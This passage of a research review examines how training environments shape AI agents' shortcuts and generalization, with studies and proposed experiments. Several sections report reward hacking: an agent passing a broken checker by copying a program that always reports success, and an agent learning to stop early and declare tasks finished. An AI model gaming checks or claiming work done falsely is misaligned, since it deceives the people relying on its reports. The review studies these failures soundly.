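*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (September 2026) tested 13 agents on the same tasks in other apps of the same kind. On task types from AndroidWorld, average success fell from 46.0% in the original apps to 32.7% in the new ones. On newly written task types, it fell from 45.2% to 31.4%. Several of the agents had trained on the AndroidWorld tasks, so memorised solutions should have made the first drop larger, but the two drops were almost equal. The agents may still have relied on familiarity with the original apps, or the new apps may have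 been harder.

Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning need not make phone agents worse outside their training environments. An agent in *UI-Mem* (2026) matched or beat its baseline in five apps left out of its training. In *OpenMobile-2* (2026), training on simulated phones raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on real devices from 57.4 to 59.6. Neither result shows how the agents would cope with individual users' settings. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that most tests use artificial or temporary changes, whereas people keep their own layouts and preferences for years.

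### An experiment on fixed copies

Researchers could test whether training in fixed environments makes agents fragile by extending the TimeWarp comparison to reinforcement learning. They would build two versions of a desktop program that differ only in the positions of buttons and menus. A separate copy of a model would train in each version, always from the same starting state. A third copy would practise the same tasks for the same number of attempts, but the layout, data and starting screen would change each time.

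The researchers would then test all three copies and the untrained model in both versions and in a new layout, with a wrong but harmless button where each of the first two copies had learned to find the right one. Before the test, they would ask every copy to read out the labels on the new screen to check that it could see them.

If training on fixed copies of the software causes the problem, the first two copies of the model should each do better in the version they were trained on, and they should click the wrong button at the old position more often than the untrained model does. The third copy should show neither pattern. If it clicked the wrong button as often as the first two, something else about the training would be the cause. If the untrained model's performance dropped as much in the new layout as that of the trained copies, training would not be the cause.

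## Which changes to an environment reduce shortcuts?

To show that a change to an environment reduces shortcuts, researchers need two training runs that differ only in that change, and a count of how often the agent uses the shortcut after each. Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the moved coin had both. Most studies of language-model agents compare only overall scores.

### How a faulty environment teaches a habit

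Some shortcuts come from errors in the environment. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated shop in which the agent had to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the cart, and no button could place the order.

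What an agent learns from an impossible task depends on the reward and the algorithm. If the reward is only pass or fail, every attempt gets the same reward, so the agent learns nothing under GRPO. If there is also a penalty of 0.01 per step, giving up after four steps scores −0.04, while searching for ten steps scores −0.10. GRPO then makes the agent more likely to give up, and it may do the same on tasks it could have finished.

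Zhang and colleagues used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each result with a learned prediction of the reward. An impossible checkout can look just like a working one, so the predicted reward is too high, and PPO penalizes correct steps when the checkout fails.

A faulty success check can reward the wrong action or punish the right one. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in TMax, a public collection of command-line tasks. In one task, the agent had to imitate a supplied program that compares version numbers. That program was broken and reported success for every input, so the agent earned full reward with a program that did the same.

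Another task asked for a web server that listens at 127.0.0.1:8080, an address that only the same computer can reach. The checker accepted only "listen 8080", without the address. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to leave out the address, and on a real machine that would open the server to other computers.

### Checking that a task can be done

Zhang and colleagues generated 500 websites and repaired them before training. To check that a task is possible, a program starts from the first page and tries sequences of available actions, up to a fixed length, until one completes the task. If none does, a repair step adds what is missing, such as a button or a form field.

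A second check keeps the recorded state accurate. Scrolling and opening pages follow fixed rules, but when an action such as "Add to cart" should change the database, a language model proposes the change. A program accepts it only if the action is allowed at that point, the change affects only permitted fields, and the resulting records are consistent. Otherwise the database stays unchanged and the agent receives a small penalty.

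The repairs raised the share of tasks that could be completed from 48.6% to 94.8%. The final figure was 92.9% when checked with a separately written search program and 91.7% when the researchers replayed a sample, so about one task in 12 may still be impossible.

The researchers then removed one component at a time, trained a new agent and tested it on the same held-out websites. With every component in place, the agent succeeded in 58.7% of attempts. Without the feasibility check, success fell to 38.5% (95% confidence interval 36.1% to 40.9%). Without the check on database changes, it fell to 48.1% (46.2% to 50.0%), although almost as many tasks remained possible as in the full version. Without this check, 14.3% of database changes broke a rule, compared with 2.8% with it. Removing the reward for partial progress, which left the websites unchanged, lowered success to 42.6%.

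In another experiment, researchers put individual defects back into repaired websites and trained agents on them again. Defects that made tasks impossible, such as a missing submit button, did the most damage, although errors in the page text were more common.

These tests of environment quality are well controlled, but they do not measure shortcuts. The researchers classified failures and found that, after the repairs, most came from the agent's own wrong clicks and missed steps. They did not test whether agents trained on broken websites had learned a particular habit, such as giving up at checkout. The agent's network also had fewer than ten million parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

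The benefit extended to other environments. Agents trained on unrepaired websites succeeded on 29.6% of WebShop tasks, compared with 43.8% for agents trained with the full method. Agents trained on the repaired websites with a reward only at the end of each task showed about half of this gain.

### Filtering command-line tasks

Yao and colleagues' method, River, discards faulty environments instead of repairing them. GPT-5.4 read the instructions, checker and files of 14,399 TMax environments and judged only 35.8% free of faults. The most common fault, in 40.4% of them, was a check that an agent could pass without doing the task. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 try each remaining task twice and dropped those it never solved, which left about 3,500.

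River also penalizes repetition. If a turn's command and output both closely resemble those of an earlier turn, training subtracts 0.05 from the later turn's advantage. This made agents repeat themselves less and raised their scores. The researchers also tried rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing. The agents checked more often, but their scores did not improve.

The table gives average scores out of 100 on four command-line benchmarks for models based on Qwen3-8B, with standard deviations over three runs.

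| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.5 ± 1.1 |
| Imitation, then 3,500 random TMax environments | 17.7 ± 0.7 |
| Imitation, then River | 19.4 ± 1.2 |

The best competing model of this size, OpenThinker-8B-RL, scored 17.8. Training on random environments produced about three-quarters of River's gain from reinforcement learning, so the faulty tasks did not prevent useful learning. Better checks may not explain all of the remaining 1.7 points, because only the River agent had the repetition penalty. The filter also changed the difficulty by removing tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve.

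The evidence for filtering is stronger in larger models. Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the filtered set produced gains that were on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than training on all of TMax. The base models, harness and algorithm were the same, but the TMax scores came from that project's own report, and the River runs used a somewhat different computing set-up.

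The filter makes mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. Its verdicts matched 94 of GPT-5.4's 105 "faulty" verdicts but only 6 of the 15 "clean" ones, so many faulty checks probably remain in the filtered set.

The study's best evidence of a learned shortcut comes from an earlier trial with a different collection, TermiGen. Half of the reward depended on the share of tests passed and half on passing all of them, so an attempt that passed three out of four tests earned 0.375. During training, the agent's scores on TermiGen rose, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell and its responses became shorter. After reading the trajectories, the researchers concluded that the agent had mainly learned to stop early and declare the task finished.

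With the same environments and reward, starting from a model trained to imitate a wider range of tasks prevented the fall in performance on outside benchmarks. That model was also trained on nearly six times as many recordings, so the amount of data may have mattered as well as its range. Both are changes to the agent's earlier training, not to the environment.

Training on more kinds of task had a modest effect. Yao and colleagues divided the filtered tasks into eight domains, such as debugging and security. Training in two domains raised success on held-out tasks from 32.3% to 49.2%, and training in all eight raised it to 53.9%. The held-out tasks came from the same filtered collection, so the result is only weak evidence of how agents would perform on unfamiliar software.

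### Invented worlds and corrected mistakes

The earlier *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to make agents less dependent on the wording of their actions. GPT-4o invented text environments suited to many people and occupations. It then played both the game master and the player, making at least two mistakes in each game and correcting them. The researchers trained models to imitate the player's correct actions, including the corrections, but not the mistakes.

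They tested the result in ALFWorld by rewording the commands in four ways. For example, "go to" became "move to", and "take the mug from the shelf" became "from the shelf take the mug". The table gives success rates in percent for models with eight billion parameters. The last column averages the four rewordings and was calculated from the paper's results. The paper's own average also includes the original wording and a run in which the other agents had no ALFWorld training.

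| Model | Trained on ALFWorld? | Original wording | Lowest with new wording | Average with new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No known agent training there | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| AgentGym | Yes | 61.9 | 29.1 | 37.5 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 67.2 | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| AgentRefine | No | 44.8 | 45.5 | 50.4 |

The two agents trained on ALFWorld lost much of their advantage when a few words changed, while AgentRefine lost nothing. But AgentRefine had not been trained on ALFWorld's commands, so it had no wording to memorise. A fairer test would train it on the same ALFWorld recordings as the other agents and then change the wording.

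The corrected mistakes do not seem to explain its robustness. In a smaller version with 8,000 recordings, average success across the original and reworded commands was 48.5% with corrections and 48.8% without them. Halving the number of recordings reduced average success to 31.0%, but it also reduced the number of invented environments, so the drop could be due to less data, less variety, or both. The corrections did help in other environments, such as BabyAI, where success was 37.1% with them and 30.4% without.

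Later experiments support the diagnosis more strongly than the proposed fix. Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. They also compared each model with its untrained version, which Fu and colleagues did not do for their fine-tuned models. Lin and colleagues varied the action names during training, which is a more specific fix than inventing new worlds.

### Wrapping an existing environment

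Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, keep an existing environment and its success check, but put a layer of software around them. The researchers work at Google Cloud AI Research and elsewhere. One of their examples is an ALFWorld task in which the agent must put a clean mug on a desk and can see the mug from the start. The software can change this task in three ways:

- A Stage changes the starting point, for example by hiding the mug in a closed drawer.
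- A Contract changes what the agent can see or do, for example by shortening the description of the room.
- A Chain adds another task, such as heating a potato.

A language model called EnvRigger designs Stages and Contracts for a particular agent. It reads the agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and writes a change that targets it. If the agent depends on an action as a shortcut, EnvRigger can block that action. The agent then tries the altered task, and EnvRigger revises or rejects versions that are impossible or too easy.

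In most of the experiments, a model turned the agent's attempts into written advice that the agent could consult in later tasks, while the agent's weights stayed fixed. The agent's average success rate on ALFWorld was 68.3% with advice from altered environments and 62.4% with advice from the original ones.

Huang and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, one in the original environments and one in the altered ones.

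| Test | Original environments | Altered environments |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar types | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| ALFWorld, held-out types | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| WebShop, average score | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| WebShop, success | 66.0% | 67.4% |

The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with tests of 140 tasks of familiar types and 134 of held-out types. If those were the test sizes, the altered environments led to nine more successes on familiar types and one fewer on held-out types. The sampling error on the familiar types would be roughly four percentage points, so even that gain is uncertain. EnvRigger can identify and block a shortcut, but the experiment did not measure how often the trained agents used one after the block was removed.

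### Which repairs have direct evidence

The table matches five kinds of shortcut with repairs that researchers have tried.

| Shortcut | Repair | Study | Was the shortcut measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item position | Move the target during training | Langosco and colleagues | Yes, but in a game-playing network |
| Action name | Use random names and explain them in the prompt | Lin and colleagues | Partly, through success with unfamiliar names |
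| Valid-action list | Train without the list | Stanford student project | Yes, by removing the list, though it found no added dependence to repair |
| Fixed layout | Train on several versions of a site | Ishmam and Marino | Partly, through scores on familiar and new versions |
| Faulty check | Repair or discard bad environments | Zhang and colleagues; Yao and colleagues | No, only scores and general types of behaviour or failure |

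The evidence for two other repairs from earlier sections, adding irrelevant text and removing scaffolds in stages, also comes mainly from scores. The evidence for randomising positions is strong in CoinRun, but a list of search results differs from a platform game because a language model already tends to treat the first result as relevant before it is placed in a mock shop.

### What randomisation costs

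Randomising a cue can slow learning. Suppose a mock shop lists ten products in random order and an agent always clicks the first one. If all eight attempts at a task show the same list, they all succeed or all fail, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from until the agent tries something else. Shuffling the list for every attempt would create differences, but they would depend only on whether the right product happened to be listed first. It is better to keep the order fixed within each group of attempts and make sure that some attempts click other products.

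Too much variation can also waste practice: Bai and colleagues' agents did worse with all 243 harnesses than with a chosen 18.

Building and checking environments takes computation too. Zhang and colleagues used an average of 18 minutes and about 116,000 tokens per website. For ALFWorld, EnvHarness used 228 million tokens, about 3.6 times as many as a method that simulated its environments with a language model. For WebArena, it used about as many tokens as VeriEnv, which also ran real software.

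A generator can also introduce new regularities. One EnvHarness change targeted agents that damaged code when editing it with sed, a standard command. Whenever the agent used sed, the wrapper secretly corrupted the indentation in two files. The resulting advice was to replace "fragile" sed commands with Python scripts. That may be sensible for some edits, but the agent learned it in an environment where sed always caused damage. Another change made agents use a site's search box by blocking them from going directly to a web address, although a competent person who knew the address would type it.

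The same problem arises with search results, because position is a useful clue in a good shop. Suppose the right product comes first 70% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the next nine places. A shopper who reads from the top and stops at the right product opens 2.5 pages on average, while one who has learned to ignore the order and opens pages at random needs 5.5. Training should therefore make position unreliable enough that checking improves results, but still useful as a clue, as the earlier mix of two invented shops did.

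### Comparing realism, difficulty and variety

None of these studies separates realism, difficulty and variety while keeping training computation equal. Researchers could do so with a simulated retailer similar to CoreCraft, built in eight versions that combine three choices:

- **Realism:** the records are tidy, or they have missing dates, conflicting entries and limits on search results.
- **Difficulty:** a typical task takes about five actions or about 20.
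- **Variety:** training uses one retailer, or 50 with different products, tools and rules.

Every run would use the same starting model, algorithm, harness and standard for checking success. The researchers should match runs by total training computation, not by number of attempts, because a 20-step task takes more computation than a five-step one. They should separately report the cost of building the environments.

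Messy records make a task harder, so the experiment needs to control for difficulty. Before training, the researchers would adjust the tasks until the original model succeeded equally often with tidy and messy records at each level of difficulty. They would do the same when comparing one retailer with 50. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of realism or variety could come from practice on harder tasks.

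All eight versions would contain the same shortcut, with the right product as the first result in 90% of tasks. Before and after training, each agent would shop in a new store where the first result was always wrong, and the researchers would count how often it bought that product without opening another. They would also measure success on live shopping sites and on unrelated office tasks. Three runs per version would make 24 runs in total, and each of the three choices would divide them into two groups of 12.

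A second set of 24 runs would put the right product first in only 70% of tasks and change nothing else. If realism, difficulty and variety raised overall success but only this change reduced careless purchases, developers would need to find and weaken misleading cues directly.
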